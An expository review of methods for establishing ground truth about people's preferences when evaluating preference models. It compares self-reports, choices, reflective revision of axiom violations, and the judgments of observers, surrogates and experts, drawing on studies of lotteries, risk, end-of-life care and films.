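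When the methods are similar, using a reader's choices instead of her survey answers makes hardly any difference to the score. A simple logistic model fitted to her own choices scored about 62%, the same as a logistic model whose weights came from her survey answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61% both with a profile based on her choices and with her survey answers alone.

Those scores don't prove that the survey answers were informative, either. With no information about any reader, o4-mini could predict the majority's choice in about two-thirds of pairs, so much of its success with individuals may come from tastes that most readers share. *LiteraryTaste* shows that literary taste is hard to predict, but it is weak evidence that choices reveal more about taste than surveys do.

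### Why the studies disagree

People looked self-aware in the homes studies and much less so in the other two. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Morris and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people reported on | The nine attributes they had seen in a table | Seven broad qualities of AI replies | Reading habits, genres and qualities of texts |
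| What the model used | The same nine attributes | Text features or other people's judgments | The text of each passage |
| When people reported | After choosing, about those choices | Before choosing, about AI in general | Before choosing, about reading in general |
| Data per person | 100 choices | About six conversations, with up to four replies in each | 100 choices |

The most important difference is probably who defined the attributes. In the homes studies, the experimenters named the attributes, varied them and asked about them in the same words, so a participant who said she cared about kitchen quality meant the same attribute that the model used. With chatbot replies, an analyst had to guess which features make a text seem factual, and a wrong guess looks the same as a participant's lack of self-knowledge. The apparent match rose about tenfold between the two measures even though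 the participants and their stated priorities were the same, which supports this explanation.

Timing may matter too. The question "How much did you care about size when you chose?" is about a choice the person has just made, whereas "How important is it that an AI system be factual?" is about AI in general. Someone who mostly asks chatbots for recipes can sincerely answer "very" to the second question.

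The homes studies were also unusually favorable to self-report. Morris and colleagues note that people rarely see their options laid out in a table, and that unlabeled attributes may be harder to notice. They suspect that repeated low-stakes choices between options with many attributes may have encouraged simple strategies, which are easier to describe. Their results therefore justify trusting people about considerations they weighed deliberately, but not about influences such as a shop display or the layout of a reply. An evaluator has to detect those by varying them and watching what people do.

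An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the length and accuracy of chatbot replies independently and asking people about those two qualities before and after they choose. Chen and colleagues propose a similar study.

### Attitudes to risk

In all of these studies, the researchers tested self-reports against choices. In research on attitudes to risk, some studies do the same, while others test choices against self-reports.

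Economists have used people's choices to decide which survey questions to ask. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) developed a short questionnaire to measure risk-taking, patience, trust, altruism, and the tendencies to return favors and to punish unfairness. They describe experiments with real payoffs as the "gold standard" for measuring such preferences, but an expensive one. They had 409 students in Bonn take part in paid experiments and answer 199 survey items. For each preference, they kept the two items that together best predicted the students' choices in the experiments.

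To measure risk-taking, the researchers offered each student 21 choices between a fixed gamble and a sure sum. The gamble gave a 50% chance of 1,000 points, worth 8 euros, and the sure sum rose in steps from nothing to 1,000 points. A student who switched to the sure sum at 400 points was fairly cautious, since the gamble paid 500 on average. Each student did this twice with slightly different amounts, and the researchers averaged the two switching points. They asked the survey questions about risk a week apart from these choices, so that students could not simply match their answers to their choices.

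The item that best predicted the paid choices was usually a hypothetical version of the same experiment. The other item was typically a general question, such as how willing the person is to take risks. Because the items were selected for predicting choices in these experiments, the questionnaire is good at predicting what people do in similar ones. If small gambles poorly predict how someone invests or drives, the selection will have favored questions with the same weakness.

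Psychologists have reason to doubt that what people say is a good standard. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, which included questions about attitudes, questions about how often people did risky things, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. People's stated attitudes correlated only weakly with their behavior in the tasks. But the stated attitudes shared a general factor, willingness to take risks, which also showed up in how often people reported smoking, gambling and similar behavior. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which draws on the same data, reports that this factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months in a subset of 109 people. Many of the tasks were much less reliable.

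That comparison is a little unfair to the tasks, because combining many measures cancels out noise that affects any single one. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison. It analyzed 358 measures taken by 579,114 people and estimated what share of the differences between people was not random error.

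| Type of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency of risky behavior | Number of days with an alcoholic drink | 0.60 |
| Behavioral task | Share of risky choices in a set of lotteries | 0.25 |

The tasks did worse despite having more data per person. Most of them had several rounds, while most of the self-report measures consisted of one question. The measures in the middle row range from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Different types of measure also agreed poorly with one another. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above about 0.39, even if they reflect exactly the same preference.

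Noise affects the economists' standard too. In the Bonn experiment, 86 of the 409 students switched back and forth between the gamble and the sure sum in at least one of the two lists. Falk and colleagues averaged the lists to reduce such errors, but students completed both in one session, so averaging doesn't correct for changes in a student's willingness to take risks from week to week.

Self-reports could still be wrong. A stable answer reflects something lasting, but that could be a self-image rather than a preference. A man who has thought of himself as a daredevil since he was 20 may give the same answer every year and still insure everything he owns. The link with smoking and gambling is better evidence because people do those things outside the laboratory. But the researchers learned about these habits by asking people, so someone who likes to seem daring could have exaggerated both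 his attitude and his habits.

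## Asking people whether they stand by their choices on reflection

To find out what a person endorses on reflection, an evaluator can show them where their choices conflict with what they say about themselves and ask which of the two they stand by.

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on a few *axioms*, general rules that a person's choices should obey. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he made choices that violated his own axioms when he first faced a puzzle about gambles set by the economist Maurice Allais, and then convinced himself that he had made an error. Experimenters have since tested whether other people would do the same.

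### Accepting a rule, breaking it and choosing what to keep

The most influential test comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, first saw a series of rules about choosing between lotteries. Six were standard axioms:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A when only A and B are on offer.
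- **Dominance:** if one lottery gives you a better chance of winning more than any amount you could name, you take it.
- **Transitivity:** if you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C.
- **Independence:** if you pick A over B, you also pick "A on heads, C on tails" over "B on heads, C on tails".
- **Branch independence:** if you pick "A on heads, C on tails" over "B on heads, C on tails", your choice stays the same when D replaces C in both.
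- **Consistency:** if you pick A over B once, you always do.

Pictures of colored circles stood for the lotteries, so subjects judged each rule without knowing the prizes. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a later choice for them or would rather choose themselves. That later choice could determine their pay, which gave them a reason to accept only rules they trusted.

Some people might accept any rule an experimenter offers. To detect this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a reversed version of each axiom. Reversed transitivity, for example, gives C instead of A to someone who picks A over B and B over C. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10%.

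Subjects then made 33 lottery choices that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Wanting to follow an axiom evidently didn't help people follow it. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, subjects saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. For example, a subject might have picked a 20% chance of $10 from a set of three lotteries, then picked a 40% chance of $6 instead when only those two were on offer. She could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

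Subjects faced 468 such conflicts with the real axioms. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of them and dropped the axiom in 13%. They left 37% unresolved, and the other 3% were mixed cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it after seeing the conflict, so by their definition nearly half of the violations were mistakes.

The unresolved cases are harder to interpret. Some subjects may want to keep a rule and make an exception to it, but others were probably tired. In a version of the experiment where refusing a rule cost $1, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

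### Which axioms people correct themselves to follow

The axioms differ widely around the 47% average. The table also shows how often people who had accepted a *reversed* rule changed their choices to fit it.

| Axiom | Conflicts with the axiom | Changed choices to fit it | Conflicts with its reverse | Changed choices to fit the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 42 | 14% |
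| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 22 | 0% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 7 | 43% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 8 | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 29 | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 16 | 44% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 124 | 20% |

The overall revision rate is 47%, but it would be 57% if every axiom counted equally, because dominance has the lowest rate and supplies over 40% of the conflicts. However, people also changed their choices 20% of the time to fit rules that make no sense, so some of the 47% may reflect a general willingness to follow rules.

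Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) reanalyzed these data one axiom at a time. People revised significantly more often for the real axiom than for its reverse in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four as mistakes.

That conclusion is too strong for consistency. People changed their choices in 79% of those conflicts, and the comparison with the reversed rule fails mainly because so few people had accepted that rule. The conclusion is better supported for independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online test of that axiom with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom 31% of the time, and to fit its reverse just as often.

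Ninety percent of subjects accepted dominance, more than accepted any other axiom, yet they revised their choices least often to follow it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize a violation of a complicated rule even when they see it on the screen. If so, leaving a choice unchanged isn't a sign that someone stands by it. An evaluator could check by asking people, before inviting them to revise, which lottery they would choose if they followed the rule, and why.

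Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, using only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. The original result replicated, but the effect was much weaker. On average, participants who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. By the same measure, the figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%.

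### Who gets counted

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Their figures therefore leave out anyone who rejected an axiom from the start and broke it deliberately, although such a person is the clearest example of an intentional violation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, let everyone revise. They also left out the reversed rules, which might have made the real ones look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" rather than rules. Participants reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. With these changes, initial acceptance averaged 61%, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence.

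The researchers chose lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break an axiom. In one problem, a number from 1 to 100 decided the prize. Both lotteries paid €30 on 20 of the numbers. The first paid €9 on 42 numbers and the second paid €9 on 38, so choosing the second violates dominance. But the first paid nothing on all 20 numbers where the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to get nothing when the other lottery paid €30 might knowingly choose the second.

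Herweg and colleagues called violating an axiom a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional.

The researchers then tried to find out why their result was so different. Showing another group the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format changed the intentional share little for the three axioms they could compare. Nobody in that group broke dominance, which could mean that the format made the better lottery obvious or that it hid the reason for regret. Counting only people who had accepted the axiom at the start had a much larger effect, lowering the intentional share by about 30 percentage points.

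Even so, the two experiments' results differ. The table shows how often people kept their choices and rejected the axiom, as a share of the cases they resolved.

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, people who first accepted the axiom | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

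Among people who had first accepted the axiom in question, Herweg's participants were much more likely to reject transitivity and branch independence, and much less likely to reject dominance. This may be because each team chose its own lotteries, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Another weakness of the 70% figure is that it can count doing nothing as intention. A participant who declined an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything was counted as intentional. Only 29% of the intentional cases involved someone who had first accepted the axiom and later dropped it. Many of the others may have thought carefully and kept their choices, but some may just have wanted to finish. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, by contrast, everyone who could revise had accepted the rule, so doing nothing always left a conflict unresolved.

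### Showing people an inconsistency, or arguing with them

An evaluator can also point out an inconsistency without first asking people to accept a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same investment in different forms, such as two chance events in a row or a single event with the same overall odds. When a student's answers to two forms differed, the researchers showed them side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both.

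Most students who reconsidered became more consistent. Among the 237 who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end.

The researchers also invited students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. But a student who guessed that the researchers wanted consistency would have done the same, since the consistent pairs needed no fixing. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of this kind puts some pressure on people to agree.

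Students did not become more consistent on an axiom about ignoring outcomes that might have happened but didn't, which suggests that the pressure was limited. If they had only been trying to please the researchers, they would probably have become more consistent on that axiom too.

A different approach is to give people arguments, as Slovic and Tversky did in the 1974 study. They used Allais's puzzle to test the *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to branch independence. When two lotteries pay the same prize on some of the tickets, the principle says that the size of that shared prize shouldn't affect which lottery you choose. People who broke the principle read an argument for following it, and people who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Many still broke it afterward, but the study had only 29 participants and no money was at stake.

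Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with real payments and 147 people. About 41% broke the principle before reading an argument, and about 41% did so afterward. Behind this stable total, a lot of people had changed their minds:

- Of the 60 who broke the principle at first, 32 (53%) followed it after reading the argument in its favor.
- Of the 87 who followed it at first, 31 (36%) switched to the choices Allais had defended.

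If Humphrey and Kruse had argued only for the principle, they would have found that about half of all violations were mistakes, close to the rates reported by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Benjamin and colleagues. Because they argued for both sides, they found that many people who obeyed the principle weren't firmly attached to it either. An evaluator who lets people reconsider only their violations will miss this.

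### How revisions can change which model wins

These differences matter when an evaluator uses revised choices as ground truth. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two options, and 20 of them break an axiom. Two models try to predict what she chose:

- **Model A** never predicts a violation. It gets the other 80 choices right and scores 80.
- **Model B** predicts 15 of the 20 violations but also predicts 5 that don't happen. It gets 15 + 75 right and scores 90.

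The evaluator then lets her reconsider, and she revises a share *r* of the 20 violations. Each revision makes one of A's wrong predictions right. It costs B a point if B had predicted the violation, and gains B a point if B had missed it. If the revisions are spread evenly over the 20 violations, the scores become

A = 80 + 20*r*

B = 90 − 15*r* + 5*r* = 90 − 10*r*

| Share of violations revised | Model A | Model B |
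|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| 30% | 86 | 87 |
| 47% | 89 | 85 |

If she revises a third of her violations, the two models are equally good at predicting the choices she stands by. If she revises 47%, the rate Nielsen and Rehbeck found, the other model does better than B, even though B was better at predicting her original choices. If she revises 30%, the share of clear-cut violations that Herweg and colleagues classed as mistakes, B is still slightly better.

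This is only an illustration, because the two published rates have different denominators. The 47% is a share of conflicts among people who had accepted the axiom, while the 30% leaves out everyone whose behavior was ambiguous. Herweg and colleagues' figures imply that there were about 380 cases in which a participant broke an axiom at least once, counting each pairing of a participant with an axiom as one case. In about 73 of them, or 19%, the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it. At that rate, B would win by 88 to 84.

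The scores also depend on which violations she revises. Suppose she revises 47% of her violations, including all 5 that B failed to predict. That could easily happen if B has learned her settled habits and misses only her slips. B would then score about 91 and A about 89. An evaluator should therefore score the models against her actual revised choices, rather than apply an average revision rate from another experiment.

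### Standing by a finished model

People can also judge a whole model of themselves, or the behavior it produces. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a service that delivers donated food to organizations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, and a program used their answers to model each person's priorities. Participants also built a model directly by deciding how much each factor should count. They then looked at both models and picked the one that represented them better. The researchers used the chosen models to cast votes on where donations should go.

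Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. This confidence matters for a system that votes on people's behalf, since they need to be able to accept it as their representative. Their confidence is weaker evidence that the models were accurate, because people in the lottery experiment described earlier could not reliably pick the AI agent that matched them better.

People can judge behavior directly without having to understand a model. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Chandrayee Basu and colleagues had people drive in a simulator and later ride in a simulated self-driving car that used several styles, including their own. People tended to prefer a more cautious style than their own, so a model that perfectly imitated their driving would have given them a car they liked less.

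This doesn't prove that they regretted how they drove, because a passenger has no control over the car and may want a wider safety margin than she would leave when driving. But Basu and colleagues also found that people preferred the style they *believed* was their own, which was usually more cautious than their actual style. So someone who asks for a car that drives as she does may want a more cautious car than her driving record would produce.

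### Agreeing too easily

Endorsement is weak evidence if people would accept almost any description of themselves. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch. Each student thought it had been written about them personally, and most rated it as accurate. Someone could likewise approve of a preference model's description of her as a person who "values fairness but is also practical" because it fits almost anyone.

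People can also agree with statements that are neither vague nor flattering, a tendency that survey researchers call *acquiescence*. In Bayle and colleagues' online experiment, 78% of participants accepted the axiom about irrelevant alternatives, and 51% accepted its reverse. The percentages add up to 129%, so at least 29% of participants accepted both rules, which always give opposite answers.

The remedy is to include descriptions that people ought to reject. The 78% means little without the 51% for comparison, and the gap between them is 27 percentage points. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, the gap for the same axiom was 71 points. Likewise, someone judging a model of herself could compare it with a model of another participant, without knowing which is which. If she picks her own no more often than chance, her approval is no evidence that the model captured what is particular to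 her.

Descriptions should also be specific enough to be wrong. "You value fairness" could fit many different food-donation models, whereas "You would send this donation 10 miles farther to reach a poorer neighborhood" is a claim the person can disagree with. With Basu and colleagues' method, passengers don't have to interpret a description because they feel the car brake late.

### When reflection creates the preference

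If people often construct preferences when asked, as Slovic argued, asking them to reflect may create the preferences they report. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported changing them all to follow the rule. This person may have used the rule to settle hard decisions rather than to correct mistakes.

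McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that rational people can have incomplete preferences. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. She could buy it for $15 one day and refuse it at the same price the next without making an error either time. If an evaluator points out the inconsistency and she decides on $14, he has learned how she resolved it, not a price she already had in mind.

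People also don't always want to remove an inconsistency once they see it. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, participants rated how fatty some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean", and again after reading that it was "15% fat". The ratings differed for 45% of participants. When the researchers showed everyone both descriptions together, only 15% changed a rating, and only 2% did after arguments for and against treating the descriptions alike. The people whose ratings had differed rated the reasonableness of this difference at 6.4 on average, on a scale with a midpoint of 6.

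The participants may well have been right to respond differently to the two descriptions. Sellers tend to mention fat when there is a lot of it, so the wording can be a clue to how the beef compares with other beef. An evaluator who treated the descriptions as equivalent, and any difference in response as a mistake, would have overruled the participants on this point.

One reply to the objection is that a preference formed through reflection can still be the right target. A person choosing a pension may have no view about risk until somebody explains the options, and she would presumably want an adviser to act on the view she forms then. Benjamin and colleagues similarly defend their method as a step toward what people would want after full deliberation. But the evaluator can't claim that the revised answer explains a person's earlier choices.

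This reply works only if the answer doesn't depend too much on how the evaluator asks. To check this, he can vary the order of the arguments, as suggested earlier, and also offer the same choices again a few weeks later without mentioning the axiom. A person who changed her mind should stick with her revised choices, while one who was going along with the experimenter may return to her original ones.

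People should also be able to say they have no preference. Being content with either lottery is a valid answer, and a model shouldn't lose a point for predicting the one a person happened not to pick.

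## Using the judgment of observers, experts and relatives

Ana's sister guessed that Ana had chosen comedy on 8 evenings out of 10. Whether her guesses count as ground truth depends on what an evaluator wants to learn. If he is studying how people judge what others like, he is trying to explain the guesses, and a good model will reproduce them, including the errors. If he wants to know what Ana likes, the guesses are only evidence, and he needs to find out how often people in the sister's position are right. Researchers can describe success at either task as agreement with human judgment, so the two are easy to confuse.

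### Modeling what observers infer

In their first experiment, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing the options someone had faced and the one they had picked. About half the students saw choices between bags of candy and sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked candy X. The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X.

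On one card, the chooser takes candy X when she could have had candy A or candy B. To show how their model scores this card, Jern and colleagues suppose that each candy is worth either 1 or 2 units to her, and that an observer starts by giving each candy a 40% chance of being worth 2.

- **If X is worth 2**, she takes it 58% of the time when A and B are both worth 1, 42% when one of them is worth 2, and 33% when both are. Weighting these cases by their probabilities (36%, 48% and 16%) gives an average of 46.3%.
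- **If X is worth 1**, the same calculation gives 24.7%.

By Bayes's rule, the probability that X is worth 2 is now

0.4 × 0.463 / (0.4 × 0.463 + 0.6 × 0.247) = 0.56

The expected value of X has risen from 1.4 to 1.56. The model ranks the cards by this expected value, and its order for the four cards below matches the students'.

| She took | She turned down | Expected value of X | Place in the students' ranking (47 = strongest evidence) |
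|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 | 11 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 | 16 |
| X | A | 1.51 | 34 |
| X | A, B | 1.56 | 38 |

The top card leaves the estimate at 1.4 because she would have received X either way.

For the full test, the researchers let the values vary continuously and did not adjust the model to fit the students' answers. The model's ranking of all 47 cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candy and 0.90 for shocks. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper by Jern, Lucas and Kemp on the same task, reported that the model's candy ranking was off by an average of 2.3 places. A rival model used only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favorite, and ignored the choice's overall probability. Its correlation with the candy ranking was −0.51.

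The model was less successful with individual students. In the shock condition, a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, fitted 21 of the 39 students better than the model did.

The choices on the cards were hypothetical, so the students and the model had no actual preference to infer. A correlation of 0.98 means the model's inferences closely match the students' average judgments, but both could still be wrong about a real chooser. Jern and colleagues give the example of a commuter who drives when she could have taken a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus shouldn't affect what we conclude about her, but the logit formula counts it as another option she rejected. If all the options are worth the same, the formula gives driving a probability of one-half with one bus and one-third with two, so the model infers a stronger liking for driving in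 the second case. Observers who made the same mistake would agree perfectly with the model.

Observers do allow for some kinds of error. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models of people with false beliefs or poor self-control. In one example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats a donut instead. A model that assumes good planning would infer that he had wanted donuts from the start, while theirs could infer that he preferred the café and had not foreseen the temptation. People who saw the same behavior also explained it by temptation or false beliefs, which is a good reason to include such biases in a model of how observers think. But finding out whether real people who eat the donut would have preferred the café requires asking them or watching what they do next.

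### Relatives and patients' wishes

The largest body of evidence on whether outsiders judge a person's preferences correctly comes from medicine. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask people who can still make decisions which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. For dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

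It isn't clear how much of this accuracy comes from knowing the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a crude rule that is based on opinion polls and uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

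A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gives enough detail for a similar comparison. It asked 200 pairs about four decisions, each involving a drug that dissolves blood clots. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the patients' most common answer.

| Decision | Surrogates | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
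| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% |

The study used a statistic called *kappa* to correct for agreement that would happen by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so they would agree about 95.1% of the time even if the surrogates knew nothing about the particular patient. The surrogates' 96% is therefore worth

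(96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1) = 0.18

In the last row, kappa was −0.02.

Surrogates might still be useful if they could identify the patients with unusual wishes, since a rule that always predicts the majority's answer is wrong for all of those patients. In the first three rows, patients gave the less common answer 67 times, and surrogates predicted it in only 12 of those cases (18%).

Partners don't always know each other's preferences either. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. Asked whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely, 81.3% answered correctly, 8.4% were wrong and the rest didn't know. But 94.6% of participants would refuse it, so assuming that everyone would refuse would have been right more often. On resuscitation, where opinion was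 more divided, 27.3% were wrong about their partner.

More than 80% of participants believed they knew their partner's wishes on treatment rather well or very well. They were overconfident, but people who claimed to know their partner's wishes very well did better than people who admitted they didn't, by an average of about half a question out of three about treatment.

Researchers disagree about whether discussing a patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded from the early studies that it does not. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and another in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values.

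Statistical models have recently outperformed partners, though by less than their accuracy suggests. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues used. One used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and the third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted wishes about resuscitation better than partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar here, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been about seven percentage points less accurate than the best model.

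### Strangers and films

Preferences about films are easier to test than wishes about medical treatment, because most people have never faced the medical situation. Lu, Ma and colleagues (*Standing in Your Shoes*) had 16 people each rate and review 15 films they had seen. Recommendation programs then picked more films, which the same people rated on a five-point scale. Three outside assessors read each person's 15 reviews and predicted the new ratings.

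Lu and colleagues describe the assessors' accuracy as moderate and encouraging. We can also use the viewers' ratings to calculate how well someone would do by making the same guess every time.

| Measure | Assessors | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rating | 32.9% | 31.4% (always 4) |
| Within one point | 77.8% | 76.2% (always 3) |
| Whether the viewer liked the film (4 or 5) | 62.1% | 50.3% (always yes) |

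The assessors had a clear lead only on the last measure. They had learned something about the viewers, but much of their apparent success on the other two measures arose because most ratings fall near the middle of the scale.

Two assessors also agreed more often with each other (67.8% of the time) than with the viewer (62.1%) about whether the viewer would like a film. People who read the same 15 reviews can form the same wrong impression, so agreement among outsiders should not count as evidence that they are right. This also applies to annotators who judge AI replies on behalf of users they have never met.

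Although the assessors were often wrong about individual films, they were good at comparing recommendation programs. Lu and colleagues ranked the programs by the viewers' own ratings, then by the assessors' predictions. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between about 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how they scored the programs. When they ranked the programs by a few held-back films from each viewer's history, tau with the ranking from viewers' own ratings was only 0.2 to 0.5.

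Averaging over many predictions cancels errors that don't favor any particular program. But if assessors overrated popular films, for example, averaging would not help, because programs that recommend popular films would look better than they are. The comparison with viewing history was also a little unfair, since the assessors had judged the same films as the viewers, while the history covered different ones.

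Strangers do slightly better than chance even without reviews to read. *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* (Vélez, Leong and colleagues, 2016) used 32 invented films and showed participants a previous participant's choices between pairs of them. Participants then predicted that person's choices among films that had not appeared in those pairs. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 59% for a logit model given the same choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

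The low score may not be the observers' fault. In another version, observers correctly predicted 77% of the choices of a simulated person who always followed fixed tastes, though they also had keywords describing each film, which made the task easier. Vélez and colleagues did not ask people to repeat their choices, so we can't tell how close 57% is to the noise ceiling.

None of these outsiders could see what the person was thinking. The observers whom Morris and colleagues recruited couldn't either, and they described the choosers' priorities less accurately than the choosers did.

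### Experts' choices as a benchmark

An economist can look at what experts buy for themselves and treat it as what other people would buy if they knew as much. The experts' choices are then a practical substitute for those of the fully informed self that philosophers describe.

The best-known example is a 2015 study in which Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues examined who pays extra for brand-name headache pills when a store's own version has the same active ingredient. The average shopper chose the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. If pharmacists differ from other shoppers only in what they know, then lack of that knowledge explains about two-thirds of brand-name purchases (17 of every 26).

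Using pharmacists' choices to judge other shoppers' choices assumes that the two groups differ only in what they know. Pharmacists might also worry less about unfamiliar packaging, or get less comfort from a brand they grew up with. A shopper who values that comfort isn't making a mistake about the ingredients. The researchers found that better-informed shoppers in general were less likely to pay extra for brands, which makes it more plausible that knowledge explains the pharmacists' choices. Telling ordinary shoppers what pharmacists know and seeing how many switch would be a more direct test.

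The assumption is much weaker where expertise changes a person's tastes. A sommelier may love a sour, cloudy wine that most of her customers would send back. Her choice is poor evidence of what they would want if they knew as much about the wine as she does. The benchmark also applies only to groups, so it can't identify which of two shoppers buying the same branded pills is making a mistake.

An expert can know a lot about the options without knowing what someone wants. According to Shalowitz and colleagues, several studies found that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates do. A doctor who knows what a ventilator does to the body can help a patient decide whether she wants one, but can't predict her decision from that knowledge alone.

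### Observers' own tastes and values

Some errors in outside judgment come from a lack of information, but others come from the observer's own preferences. Vélez and colleagues estimated how much each participant relied on the other person's past choices and how much on their own taste in films. Many relied entirely on the other person's choices, but a smaller group seemed to predict what they would have chosen themselves. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, who found that people's opinions of political candidates influenced how they thought others felt about those candidates, even others who had voted differently. In medicine, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates want to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own.

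It is sensible for observers to rely on their own taste when they have little else to go on, because people who know each other often like similar things. This can even make an observer look perceptive, as Ana's sister could score well just because she loves comedies herself. To detect this, an evaluator can record the observer's preferences and look at the cases where they differ from the person's. The observer is projecting if her errors in those cases mostly match her own tastes.

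Observers' judgments of what someone *really* wants may also depend on what the observers consider good. In one study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), participants read about people who had changed morally for better or worse, such as a father who had neglected his children and then reformed. They said whether the new behavior came from the person's deepest self, from a surface self shaped by society, or from neither. Participants were more likely to attribute the new behavior to the deepest, or "true", self when the change was for the better.

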